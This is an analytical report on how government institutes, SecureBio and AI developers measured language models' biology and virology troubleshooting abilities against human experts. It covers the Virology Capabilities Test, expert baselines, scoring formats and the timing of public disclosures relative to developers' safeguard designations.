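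US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported two extra experiments on o1 that gave opposing results. In one, US AISI asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took the most common answer. With this method and software tools, o1 matched the experts on a set where its single answers had been weaker. The method takes no skill and only a little more money, so an ordinary user could do the same. US AISI did not repeat the experiment on the sequence questions because there were so many that it would have been expensive.

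The other experiment tested whether the multiple-choice format inflated the models' scores, since models can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones. US AISI removed the options from 200 sequence questions, each with a single unambiguous answer. Scores for o1 and most of the other models generally fell on all but one of the five types of question. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. A marker checking whether the model understood the problem might have accepted those, so the drop overstates how much the models had relied on the options.

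The official summary of the Claude test reported that the model was significantly below experts "in most instances" and at times exceeded them when it had tools. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wants Congress to give US AISI formal authority, focused on the results with tools. It wrote that Claude had matched and at times exceeded experts at working with DNA and protein sequences, that publicly known methods had defeated its safeguards in most cases, and that together these were "a terrible combination". Both accounts are accurate about the sequence questions, but the advocacy group left out the three question sets on which Claude was significantly weaker than the experts, including the one that tests troubleshooting.

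By contrast, the summary for o1 left the experts out of its biology findings. It compared o1 only with other models and reported that o1 was generally comparable to the best of them. It omitted that o1 had trailed experts on four sets, and that o1 had equalled them on one of those when US AISI counted votes.

### Why the American results looked milder

In May 2024, UK AISI found that three unnamed models performed as well as experts. Six months later, US AISI found that a newer and presumably stronger model performed significantly below experts on three of five question sets. Models did not get worse at biology during those months, so the difference must come from the tests.

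The British and American questions tested different things. Two of the five American sets, with 425 of the 1,166 questions, tested whether a model could read the figures and tables in research papers, a skill that is useful to scientists but has little to do with advising someone at a laboratory bench. The British questions imitated requests for help with scientific work, on subjects UK AISI had chosen because they mattered for security. US AISI did not select subjects on that basis. It noted that its tests covered practical research tasks and left out what it called "unequivocally risky activities", including knowledge of biological weapons.

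The multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain the gap, because models tend to do better when they can see the options, as the experiment with o1 suggested. If the format had been the only difference, the American results would have looked more alarming than the British ones.

The two tests also used different experts under different rules, so "expert level" on one doesn't necessarily mean the same thing on the other. UK AISI's questions were so hard that its own specialists, with web access and an hour for each question, got fewer than half of them fully right, according to the institute's later figures. A model can therefore beat the specialists' score while still getting many answers wrong. Neither group of experts is the right comparison in general, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise testers to agree beforehand with those who will use the results on which people a model would have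 to outperform to cause concern.

The institutes' short time with each model also lowered the scores, though probably by less. Both technical reports describe a limited period of access in which staff ran trial versions, fixed faults in their set-up and then ran the full tests. Staff spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, and they expected real users to find techniques they had missed. The early version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to build workarounds. They made no claims about how other versions would perform.

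Limited testing time before release cannot be the main reason the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below the experts on most question sets. US AISI gave the same questions to models that had been public for months, including the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they scored about the same. If limited time had been holding scores down, the older models should have done noticeably better. The similar results, measured against the same experts, suggest that the questions and the baseline account for most of the gap.

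The way the institutes presented their results made them look even milder. Both summaries compared each new model mainly with models already on the market, and a model on a par with its predecessors sounds like no news. These comparisons show what a new release adds rather than how capable models have become. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem by using a fixed baseline year in their thresholds. US AISI and UK AISI intended the comparisons to aid scientific interpretation, and warned in their reports against using them to rank products.

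Like Ho and Berg, US AISI's researchers thought a low score more informative than a high one. They wrote that a model at or above expert level needs other tests, such as trials in which people do laboratory work with its help. Without such trials, they remained uncertain how o1's abilities in biology might translate into real-world risk.

### The results that UK AISI did not publish

According to the same sentence in both summaries, the biology findings come from the American tests alone because UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". UK AISI had therefore tested both models in biology. It published its results on hacking, software and, for Claude, safeguards, but gave no reason for leaving biology out.

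The obvious reason for withholding results is security, and the institute later cited the risk of misuse when it withheld details of its most sensitive tests. That is a good reason to hide questions, tasks and answers, but a weaker one for hiding a score, which is of little use to an attacker. In May 2024 the institute had described its biology results in words while keeping the questions secret, and it could have done so again.

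It did publish a related result. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a method for judging whether a model can write complete instructions for a scientific project. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* listing dates the post to 3 December 2024, two weeks after the summary on Claude and two weeks before the one on o1. Each task takes an expert several hours, compared with a few minutes for an ordinary question. An automatic grader scores the answer from 0 to 10 against a list of requirements, and an answer that scores below 5 lacks an essential component and would not work.

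As a harmless example, they asked models how to genetically modify a petunia so that a weedkiller would not harm it and the change would not spread to other plants. The grader judged 86% of o1-preview's answers good enough to work. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose biology results UK AISI had declined to publish two weeks earlier, came second with 61%. Access to a hand-picked collection of research papers raised Claude's scores considerably but made little difference to o1-preview's.

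Pencharz and colleagues gave human specialists a small sample of the answers that the grader had passed. The specialists marked down more than 70% of them, often because the answer described a component in general terms where the rules required a specific one. If all the marked-down answers had fallen below the pass mark and the sample was typical, o1-preview's 86% would have dropped to about a quarter. The specialists had followed the written rules strictly, and the researchers were unsure whether the requirement to name a specific component mattered. The study also had no human baseline, so it couldn't show whether a specialist would have written better instructions than o1-preview.

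The petunia post let outsiders see how UK AISI was working and roughly how two leading models compared. But nobody outside the government and the companies could learn how the institute judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 on the subjects it considered sensitive.

### The dates in the Trends Report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published on 18 December 2025, exactly a year after the o1 summary, gave the first public account of the institute's two years of testing, which covered more than 30 models. In an accompanying post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute explained that it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, but had decided that the public needed them because AI was advancing so quickly.

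The institute gave dates for when models first showed several biology or chemistry capabilities that it considered significant. It tested models with open questions like those of May 2024, troubleshooting questions in words or pictures, and long tasks like the petunia one. The last column of the table counts back from 22 May 2025, when Anthropic announced its protections for Claude Opus 4.

| What a model did for the first time | UK AISI's date | Experts' own score | Time before Anthropic's designation |
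|---|---|---|---|
| Beat experts on open biology questions | First quarter of 2024 | 38% | 14 to 17 months |
| Beat experts on written troubleshooting | Mid-2024 | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | About 11 months |
| Beat experts on open chemistry questions | Third quarter of 2024 | 48% | 8 to 11 months |
| Wrote laboratory protocols judged feasible | Late 2024 | Not applicable, as the pass mark was 5 out of 10 | 5 to 8 months |
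| Beat experts on troubleshooting with images | Second quarter of 2025 | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Same quarter |

By the time of publication the models were well past these points. The best scored up to 60% higher than experts on open biology questions and almost 90% higher on troubleshooting, and every leading model that UK AISI tested could beat its experts at troubleshooting. These percentages are relative, so an expert score of 44% and a lead of almost 90% imply that the best model got a little over 80% of the troubleshooting questions right. The institute also reported that novices using a model wrote feasible protocols more often than novices using only the internet.

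The date for feasible protocols depends on the kind of automatic grading that the petunia experts had found too lenient a year earlier. UK AISI had since tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scores, so the later claim has stronger support than automatic grading alone would give it. The troubleshooting scores also came from automatic graders, and the institute said that checking those graders remained a concern.

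The result with images is the hardest to place before or after a designation. UK AISI built these tests around problems that a beginner meets in the laboratory and might photograph, such as signs of contamination or an instrument reading. A model outperformed the experts on two of the three tasks in the second quarter of 2025. That quarter, OpenAI released o3, which it left below its High threshold, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which it designated. UK AISI does not name the models, so the one that outperformed the experts could have been either of these or neither. If it was Claude Opus 4, the result coincided with the designation, but if it was o3, UK AISI had evidence of expert-level help from a model that OpenAI considered short of High.

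### Checking the later account against the earlier one

UK AISI's May 2024 post and December 2025 Trends Report describe overlapping work but do not quite match. In the post, UK AISI wrote that most models performed at a level similar to experts on open-ended biology questions. In the report, it wrote that models had performed better than biology experts on such questions since the beginning of 2024. The newest models available for the May tests were from early 2024.

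The two accounts differ partly because they summarise different things. The May post described five models together, and "similar" was a fair word for the group, since one was clearly behind, one slightly behind and one ahead on some topics. The Trends Report traces the best score so far at each date, so one model slightly above the experts is enough to move the line. The questions probably differed too. The May tests had more than 600 questions in four areas, while the later tests had separate biology and chemistry sets of more than 280 questions each. The grader had also improved.

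The dates UK AISI assigned to its results matter more. According to an appendix, the institute plots each result at the date the developer first released the model, even if it tested a later version. It did test later versions of some models from before 2025, and it accepts that its charts may therefore understate the pace of improvement. For example, if a developer released a model in February 2024 and updated it in November, and UK AISI tested only the update, the chart would show in February an ability that the model might not have had until November. The first crossing in biology could appear too early for this reason. If so, the May 2024 post, which made no such adjustment, would be the better guide to what models could do that spring.

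In the accompanying post, UK AISI writes that it first tested a model that surpassed biology PhD holders "in 2024", without specifying the quarter. By this account, the test itself, and not only the model's release, took place in 2024. The safest reading of the two accounts together is that models were level with experts by May 2024 and ahead of them by the end of that year.

The institute also gives two figures for how well the experts did. Its chart of biology results shows a baseline of 38%, but the text gives PhD holders' scores as approximately 40 to 50%. The accompanying post applies that range to biology PhD holders on the biology questions, which conflicts with the 38% in the chart just below. The range was most likely meant to cover both subjects loosely, since the chemistry baseline was 48%.

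The choice of expert baseline has a modest effect on the size of the models' lead and could have a larger effect on the date they first passed the experts. A score 60% above a baseline of 38% is about 61%. That score would be about 35% above a baseline of 45%, and a little over 20% above one of 50%. Models in late 2025 were ahead of the experts on any of these figures. But an earlier model that scored 42% would have passed a baseline of 38% and missed one of 45%. If the higher baseline were right, models would have first passed the experts later, though not much later given how fast they were improving.

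The experts' qualifications also leave room for doubt. The institute describes them as people with doctorates or equivalent professionals, such as those with four or more years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist may know a lot about biological risk but have little laboratory experience. The institute does not break down the scores by background, so readers cannot tell how much such people affected the average. This matters more for the claim that a model has outperformed trained biologists than for the general trend, which compares every model with the same experts.

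### One result from mid-2024 to December 2025

UK AISI reported that it first saw a model outperform human experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024. This result is the best test of whether the institute warned first, because it has a reasonably firm date and concerns the practical help that biosecurity researchers worry about.

The measurement probably took place in 2024. The institute says that it first tested a model that surpassed biologists on its question sets that year, and the troubleshooting questions were a subset of those sets. It would have been odd to score that subset only much later. Models surpassed experts on troubleshooting later than on biology as a whole, which fits the baselines. Experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions and 38% overall, so models needed a higher score to beat them on troubleshooting.

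If the measurement dates from around the end of June 2024, it came nearly 11 months before Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4 and about a year before OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent. The British institute published its result about 18 months after the measurement, 30 weeks after Anthropic's decision and 22 weeks after OpenAI's. SecureBio and its partners had published their virology troubleshooting result eight months before the institute did.

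A government therefore had evidence of expert-level troubleshooting well before either company acted, but published it only after the companies had treated the capability as dangerous and a non-profit had reported it. Biosecurity officials in other countries, independent researchers and the public could not have used the result to press a company for earlier safeguards. The institute had published biology results in anonymous form in May 2024 without giving away its questions, so it could have done the same that summer.

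UK AISI has not published the date when the developer learned of the troubleshooting result, so it is unclear whether the warning reached anyone who could act on it. UK AISI's practice in this period suggests that it told the developer early, since it sent each developer detailed findings in May 2024 and told Anthropic and OpenAI what it had found in the joint tests before the tested models were released. If it did the same here, the developer knew about the result in 2024 and made no designation based on it. That would not have breached the developer's policy, because the test did not measure uplift.

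An earlier date for the developer would also not show that Anthropic or OpenAI received this warning, because UK AISI did not say whose model was the first to beat its experts. Google, Meta and other companies were also releasing strong models in 2024.

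## The virology troubleshooting test published in April 2025

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) came out in late April 2025, about a month before Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4 and twelve weeks before OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent. Researchers outside government built it to measure troubleshooting skill in virology while UK AISI was keeping its own troubleshooting result private. According to Chow, they came from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and UFABC, a Brazilian university. The VCT soon became a standard test, and Ho and Berg counted it among the three most common public tests of biological risk from AI.

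### How the researchers built the test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* presents the VCT as a way to measure help with laboratory work, which exam-style questions miss. A scientist whose experiment has failed often has to interpret an ambiguous picture and draw on advice shared in lab meetings and hallway conversations. The VCT's troubleshooting questions imitate that situation, and about two thirds include an image.

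The questions cover virology methods that could be used for either beneficial research or misuse, along with some closely related methods. The makers left out general molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology they judged too hazardous. A VCT score is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability in biology as a whole, and it does not show how a model would handle the most dangerous requests. SecureBio says the test does not measure hazardousness as such, because researchers use all its methods every day for beneficial work.

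SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. It required at least one year of graduate-level research, and the average was just under six years. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. People without expertise then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and the test's makers discarded any they could solve. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

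The test was hard by design because its web-search filter removed questions that a determined amateur could answer by searching. Web access could still help with some of the remaining questions. When OpenAI tested its own models on a set of SecureBio's virology questions, a model with web access did better than one without, although it found no ready-made answers. The useful information was scattered online, and a model could combine it when the amateurs could not.

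### How the scoring works

Test-takers can answer the questions in their own words or in a multiple-choice version. Most published scores use a version in which each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones. There is no partial credit, so a person who judges five of six statements correctly gets the same zero as one who judges none correctly. Random guessing rarely succeeds, since there are 64 ways to mark six statements as true or false.

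To set the expert baseline, the test's makers asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each of them questions only from those areas. Ho and Berg note that the experts could also use the internet.

The makers compared models with these experts in two ways. The first compares a model's score on all 322 questions with the experts' average score on their own subsets. This favours the experts, because the model has to cover every speciality. The second scores the model on the same questions each expert answered and counts how many experts it beats. The result is a percentile, so a model at the 75th percentile outscored three quarters of the experts on questions in their own specialities.

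### The results

| Test-taker | Score | Experts outscored on matched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% (average) | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |

SecureBio highlighted these figures. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told Chow that the results made him a "little nervous", since almost anyone could now consult an AI virology expert that would not judge them. Donoughe and his co-authors recommended that developers remove the most sensitive virology abilities from public models and limit access to identified researchers at institutions with suitable safety procedures.

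SecureBio also found that the earliest model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. SecureBio had not expected to find that models had begun to overtake virologists a year earlier. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the first versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came before the reasoning models of late 2024, which many people credited with the jump in scientific ability. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

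UK AISI, using different questions and experts, dates the first model to beat its experts at written troubleshooting to mid-2024, a few months after SecureBio's date of February 2024. The agreement between two separate tests is better evidence than either alone. But February 2024 is when the model was released, not when SecureBio tested it. The VCT did not exist then, so nobody could have used it to raise the alarm. The public learned Gemini 1.5 Pro's result 14 months after the model's release, and o3's result about a week after its release.

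The number of models that had passed the experts depends on whether the experts' average or median is used. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, all but one of the leading models outperformed the experts. The exception was probably GPT-4o, which scored 19% according to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that collects VCT scores. Yet Hendrycks and Hiscott included GPT-4o among the models that had outscored more than half of the virologists. These claims can both be true if a few strong specialists pull the average well above the median. If five experts scored 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 50%, for example, a model with 19% would beat three of them but fall short of their 22% average. The median is easier to pass in such cases, and SecureBio used it for its February 2024 date.

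### What a 22% expert score means

The virologists' score of 22.1% is low largely because a question counts as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. It does not mean that virologists are wrong about their own work four times out of five. As a simplified example, suppose that every question has six unrelated statements and that an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time. The expert would get all six right about 22% of the time (0.78⁶). A model that judges each statement correctly 87% of the time would get about 43% of the questions right, nearly twice the expert's score, although it is nine percentage points better on each statement.

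Virologists' scores depend on the format of the test. They averaged 22% on the published version, but OpenAI tested its models on 350 of SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions in a version where the test-taker picks a single answer, and its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives the average human score on that version as 40%. The two sets differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but the 22% describes performance on only one version of a hard test.

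The answer key also affects the experts' score. A few virologists agreed on each correct answer on the VCT, so an expert who would have handled the problem differently gets no credit, even if the other approach would work in that expert's own laboratory. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than it had anticipated at identifying the consensus of their field, and that leading models were surprisingly good at it. It compared this to the wisdom of crowds. The models had learned from papers, online forums and patents by many specialists, so their answers resembled the specialists' combined view.

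The experts in the baseline therefore lacked the colleagues a stuck scientist can usually turn to for help. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's post recalled showing pictures of failed experiments during a doctorate to several people, each with years of practice in some variation of the technique. A panel of virologists would presumably score well above 22.1%, since the answer key is itself such a panel's judgment.

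The VCT compares models with individual virologists, and OpenAI's other tests give an idea of how much better experts do together. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) reports that on questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, the median expert scored 42% and the experts' consensus 54%. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% and the consensus 80%. Deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports, scored 68% to 72% on that second test, better than most individual experts but worse than the consensus.

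Some answers in the key may also be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and began to consider how to measure progress in subjects where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. Errors in the key would lower everyone's score, but would most affect test-takers who answered correctly where the key was wrong.

The term "expert" is also broad. The Center for AI Safety describes the question-writers as PhD-level virologists, but SecureBio's minimum was one year of graduate research. If the baseline group met the same minimum, some of the specialists whom o3 outscored were still in training. The baseline may also have been lower because participants put little effort into hard questions, a problem Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had seen at UK AISI.

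The comparison between people and models is still meaningful, because both were marked against the same answer key under the same rule. On virology problems of this kind, o3 is about twice as likely to give the full consensus answer as a single virologist who specialises in the subject. It also replies within minutes, and a person can ask it as many times as they like. However, o3 failed to give the full consensus answer on more than half of the questions.

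SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part whether a language model that matched their own performance on questions like these would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, but every one of them said they were not using language models in their work at the time.

### Justen's comparison across eight tests

A single test from one group of researchers could have had quirks that favoured language models. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) provided a wider check on 9 May 2025, 13 days before Anthropic's designation. It tested 27 models from the major developers, dating from November 2022 to April 2025, on eight biology benchmarks covering molecular biology, genetics, cloning, virology and biosecurity. Justen ran every model ten times on each benchmark because a model can answer the same question differently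 each time.

One of the eight tests was the text-only part of the VCT. Between the release of ChatGPT and the spring of 2025, the top score on it rose more than fourfold, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. The best model of late 2022 had therefore scored no more than about half as high as the experts. If the experts got about 22% on the text-only questions, o3 got about 44% and the late-2022 model got no more than about 11%.

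Several models also matched or exceeded experts on other biology tests, including the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and in WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They did the same on LAB-Bench's cloning questions. Six months earlier, US AISI had found the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet significantly weaker than experts on the cloning questions, but Justen's study included newer models.

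Justen also found that asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step did not substantially improve its scores over simply asking the question. Features that let a model reason at greater length, such as those in o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually helped. This agrees with SecureBio's observation that models matched experts before reasoning models existed and then pulled further ahead.

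On three older tests, scores levelled off well below 100%. Justen took this as a sign of saturation and of mistakes in the answer keys, since a model loses marks for a correct answer where the key is wrong. Ho and Berg drew on Justen's data when they reported that most public biology tests were no longer useful and that the VCT was an exception. Scores on the VCT could eventually level off below 100% for the same reason.

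Justen's study is a useful check, but it has ties to the VCT's makers. The MIT Media Lab lists the paper among its publications and was one of the four institutions behind the test. Because the study covered models that developers had already released, it could show how fast abilities had grown but could not give any developer advance notice about a particular model.

### Who had the test before April 2025

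The VCT's makers gave companies their questions well before they published the paper. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, Anthropic described the test as not yet public but already in use at the major developers, which had received it through the Frontier Model Forum. Nine months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic repeated that the test "is shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum".

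Anthropic worked with specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte to collect its own expert scores on a subset of the test's questions, and found that human experts did well only within their narrow fields. Both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 scored above the human baseline. Recruiting and testing experts takes time, so Anthropic must have had the questions for a while before the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card appeared. It still classified Claude 3.7 Sonnet as below its biology threshold.

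The next day, OpenAI reported scores on the 350 SecureBio questions in its system card for deep research, dated 25 February. A version without safety training scored 62%, 21 points above GPT-4o, and the released version scored 55%. OpenAI's safety measures therefore lowered the score by only seven points, perhaps because the questions concern ordinary laboratory problems that a model has little reason to refuse. Every model listed scored above the average human. OpenAI rated deep research Medium, one level below High.

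OpenAI used a different number of questions and a different format, so its scores are not directly comparable with the published VCT results. Its 350 questions were probably an earlier selection from the same pool, which had held more than 500 before review. TakeoverBench lists GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February, at 28% on the VCT, above the experts' average. Deep research's 55% came from OpenAI's version of the test, so the two scores do not show how the models compare.

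OpenAI published the o3 system card on 16 April, about a week before the VCT paper came out. In it, OpenAI reported that all of its models, including GPT-4o from the previous year, had scored above the human average of 40% on the SecureBio questions.

Google DeepMind used an earlier version of the test on Gemini, and xAI had referred to the work in its February memo. Given the Forum's role, its other members may also have had the questions, although Anthropic did not name the developers using them.

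| Date in 2025 | Who published | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | Two Claude models had passed the human baseline on an unpublished SecureBio test |
| 25 February | OpenAI | All listed models had beaten the average human on 350 SecureBio questions |
| 19 March | Anthropic | Claude had gone from below the experts to well above them in a year |
| 16 April | OpenAI | Experts averaged 40% in the single-answer format, and every OpenAI model tested did better |
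| Late April | SecureBio and its partners | How the test worked, how experts scored on it, and how models from several companies compared |

### Whether April 2025 was the first warning

The April paper came after earlier warnings, including a public one. Developers had the questions, and the results of running their own models on them, by February at the latest. Eight weeks before the paper appeared, Anthropic's system card reported that two Claude models had passed the expert baseline. Anthropic repeated the finding more prominently in a blog post on 19 March, more than three weeks after the card came out.

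Still, the February disclosures would have been easy to miss. Anthropic gave its result in a chart and two sentences deep in a long technical document. OpenAI listed its result as "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology", among several other biology tests. Neither company explained how the questions were made, and each reported only on its own models. A reader of both documents could have worked out that models from two companies scored higher than virologists, but would have had little basis for judging how much that mattered.

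The April 2025 paper explained how the test worked, reported how experts scored in their own fields, and compared models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI under the same rules. It is best described as the first public account that people outside the companies could examine and dispute, and the first in which the evaluators, who had no product to launch, reported the results themselves.

The developers could announce the result first only because SecureBio and its partners had shared the test with them before publishing it. If SecureBio had withheld the questions until April, its paper would have been the first public warning from this test, and the companies would have learned about their own models later.

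By either date, the finding came before the designations. Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4 twelve weeks after its February disclosure, and OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent about 20 weeks after its February card. Both companies had therefore known for months that their models outscored virologists when they decided a new model needed stronger safeguards.

### Scores since publication

The best scores kept rising after April 2025, though more slowly. The record rose from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33.6% in October 2024 to o1's 35%, then to o3's 43.8% in April 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, up from 42.9% for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic gave its models search tools on tests of this kind and reported the highest score from several versions of each model, so its figures may be slightly high compared with SecureBio's.

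In April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 for a week. The later version averaged 52.0% on the original 322 questions over at least ten runs, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. It was the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert who had taken the test. From o3 to GPT-5.5, the top score rose by about eight points in a year, roughly 40% of the earlier pace.

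By then, the comparison with humans could no longer show improvement, because a model cannot rank above the 100th percentile. Scores could still rise, since GPT-5.5 missed almost half of the questions, but some of the remaining points may be out of reach if some keyed answers are wrong. A newer model whose score stalls somewhere above 50% might have reached the highest score the test allows.

Safeguards had also begun to make newer models harder to measure. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions, and OpenAI had switched off its separate filter for biological content during the assessment. But Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a related SecureBio test about pathogens of particular concern. A low score can now mean that a model knows little or that it refused to answer, so SecureBio reports separate scores for the questions a model did answer.

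By late 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, also scored far above the experts. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection compared its open-weight model Beam with 12 others on only the questions without images. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, and Beam tied for third at 52%. Experts had scored 21.1% on the same questions. These scores are not comparable to GPT-5.5's 52.0%, which also covers the questions with images.

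Reflection's report also gives a different size for the test, 279 questions instead of 322. SecureBio had issued a second version, VCT-V2, on 24 July 2026, with 172 questions that use images and 107 that don't. The original had 221 and 101. Because the new version has six more text questions, SecureBio must have done more than remove questions. It may have written new text questions or rewritten some image questions as text. The models' disagreements with the answer key are one plausible reason for the revision. Reflection used only the 107 text questions, about a third as many as the original test had in total.

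The test now exists in four sizes, which readers may mistake for a single test: the 350 questions that OpenAI used in early 2025, the 322 in the published version, the 279 in the second version and the 107 text questions in Reflection's report. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, an OpenAI safety report from May 2026, still had a section on virology troubleshooting. Readers can't assess a claim that scores have risen without knowing the version, the format and whether the model saw the images.

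Beam's results also show that some developers had come to give a high VCT score little weight. *Beam Model Technical Report* puts the model 31 points above the human experts but rates its effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", meaning it adds nothing material to what comparable open-weight models already offer. Reflection also based the rating on several other kinds of evidence, including a small trial with 20 novices. But a rating defined by comparison with existing models can stay low however far those models surpass the experts. The Frontier Model Forum had described this problem when it explained why developers chose fixed baseline years.

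## What developers had said before the outside results appeared

Anthropic and OpenAI both had SecureBio's virology questions before the public did, and both had begun making statements about AI and biology even earlier. Anthropic's statements go back to July 2023, almost ten months before UK AISI published its first results. Some of the companies' statements reported test scores that readers could compare with other results, and some predicted what a future model would do.

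### Anthropic's forecast of July 2023

On 26 July 2023, Anthropic described a six-month project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information from its model. The experts used a private interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products, and learned how to get past the model's refusals.

Anthropic reported that current models could sometimes give accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though infrequently in most of the areas it studied. Larger models did better, and Anthropic thought that access to software tools could add to their abilities. It judged that the extra help to an attacker, compared with the internet alone, was probably small but growing fast. It wrote that the risk might become real within two to three years, "rather than five or more".

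Anthropic published no scores and no expert baseline, so nobody outside could check its judgement. It considered the details too sensitive to release, but was briefing governments and other developers on them. Outside experts had produced much of the evidence, and Anthropic decided how much of it to publish. It also called for impartial third parties to run tests of this kind, and said a very important next experiment would compare the help a model gives with the help a search engine gives, which is a measure of uplift.

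### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI published such a measurement six months later, on 31 January 2024. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, its best model at the time.

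Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks and the marking scheme. Its specialist scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second outside expert confirmed the scores. Participants worked alone for up to five hours and did no laboratory work.

Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Only the experts had a version of the model that answered dangerous questions without refusing, which may partly explain why the students gained less.

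The trial was too small to rule out a gain that mattered. With 25 people in each arm, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of two points, for example, the trial was likely to find only a true gain of about 1.6 points or more. OpenAI acknowledged that only very large effects would have shown up. It had hoped the method could serve as a "tripwire" for further testing, but it had not settled how large an effect should cause concern and trigger that testing.

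In January 2024, RAND published a study in which small groups planned a hypothetical attack with or without a language model. The RAND team concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, as quoted by Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. This was more reassuring than what OpenAI, which sold language models, reported the same month. Walsh thought that both RAND and OpenAI might have overstated their results, and pointed out that RAND had looked only at planning.

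### From "Medium" to "on the cusp"

OpenAI's policy at the time rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas of risk, and allowed the company to release a model rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place. In the system card for o1-preview, dated 12 September 2024, OpenAI (2024) rated the model Medium for biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. The company considered the risk limited because such experts already knew a great deal, but thought the ability might be a "leading indicator of future developments". It said the model did not enable novices to create a threat because they would still need hands-on laboratory skills, an argument Righetti later questioned.

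For its main evidence, OpenAI asked 44 biology experts to choose the better of two answers to questions about biological threats, one written by a model and one by a human expert. OpenAI drew the human answers at random from the three best that experts with internet access had written, so the models faced a strong baseline. The version of o1-preview without safety training won 72% of the comparisons on accuracy. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, won about half.

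OpenAI also gave the models a test of tacit knowledge that it had made with Gryphon Scientific. GPT-4o scored 67% and o1-preview 69%, but the September card included no expert score for comparison, as Righetti complained. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published on 5 December, reported that the median expert had scored 57%, lower than every model OpenAI tested. GPT-4o had therefore probably outscored the typical expert on this troubleshooting test while OpenAI rated it Low.

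The December card also shows that OpenAI already had SecureBio's 350 virology questions, twelve weeks before the February 2025 card and more than four months before the VCT paper. The released version of o1 scored 59%, 18 points above GPT-4o, which implies that GPT-4o scored 41%. OpenAI published no human score for the questions in December, so readers could not know that both models had beaten the human average of 40%.

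OpenAI kept the Medium rating for o1 and repeated its argument about laboratory skills. Outside specialists from Signature Science, a national security company, examined 34 scenarios for designing new weapons and rated 22 of them Medium, 12 Low and none High. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards, partly by removing sensitive material from the training data and writing new rules on what the model should refuse. It described its test results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better prompting or longer use might bring out more.

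OpenAI had changed its assessment by 25 February 2025, when it published the system card for deep research. The summary of the biology results no longer included the argument that models could not replace hands-on skills. OpenAI now wrote that several evaluations showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold "in the near future". It still rated deep research Medium.

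Scores on the SecureBio questions alone cannot explain the change. The released version of deep research scored four points below the released o1, and even the version without safety training scored only three points above it. OpenAI reported that its long written questions about biological threats were nearly saturated, which would have left it with less evidence that its models fell short. But the company did not explain why it had stopped relying on the point about laboratory skills.

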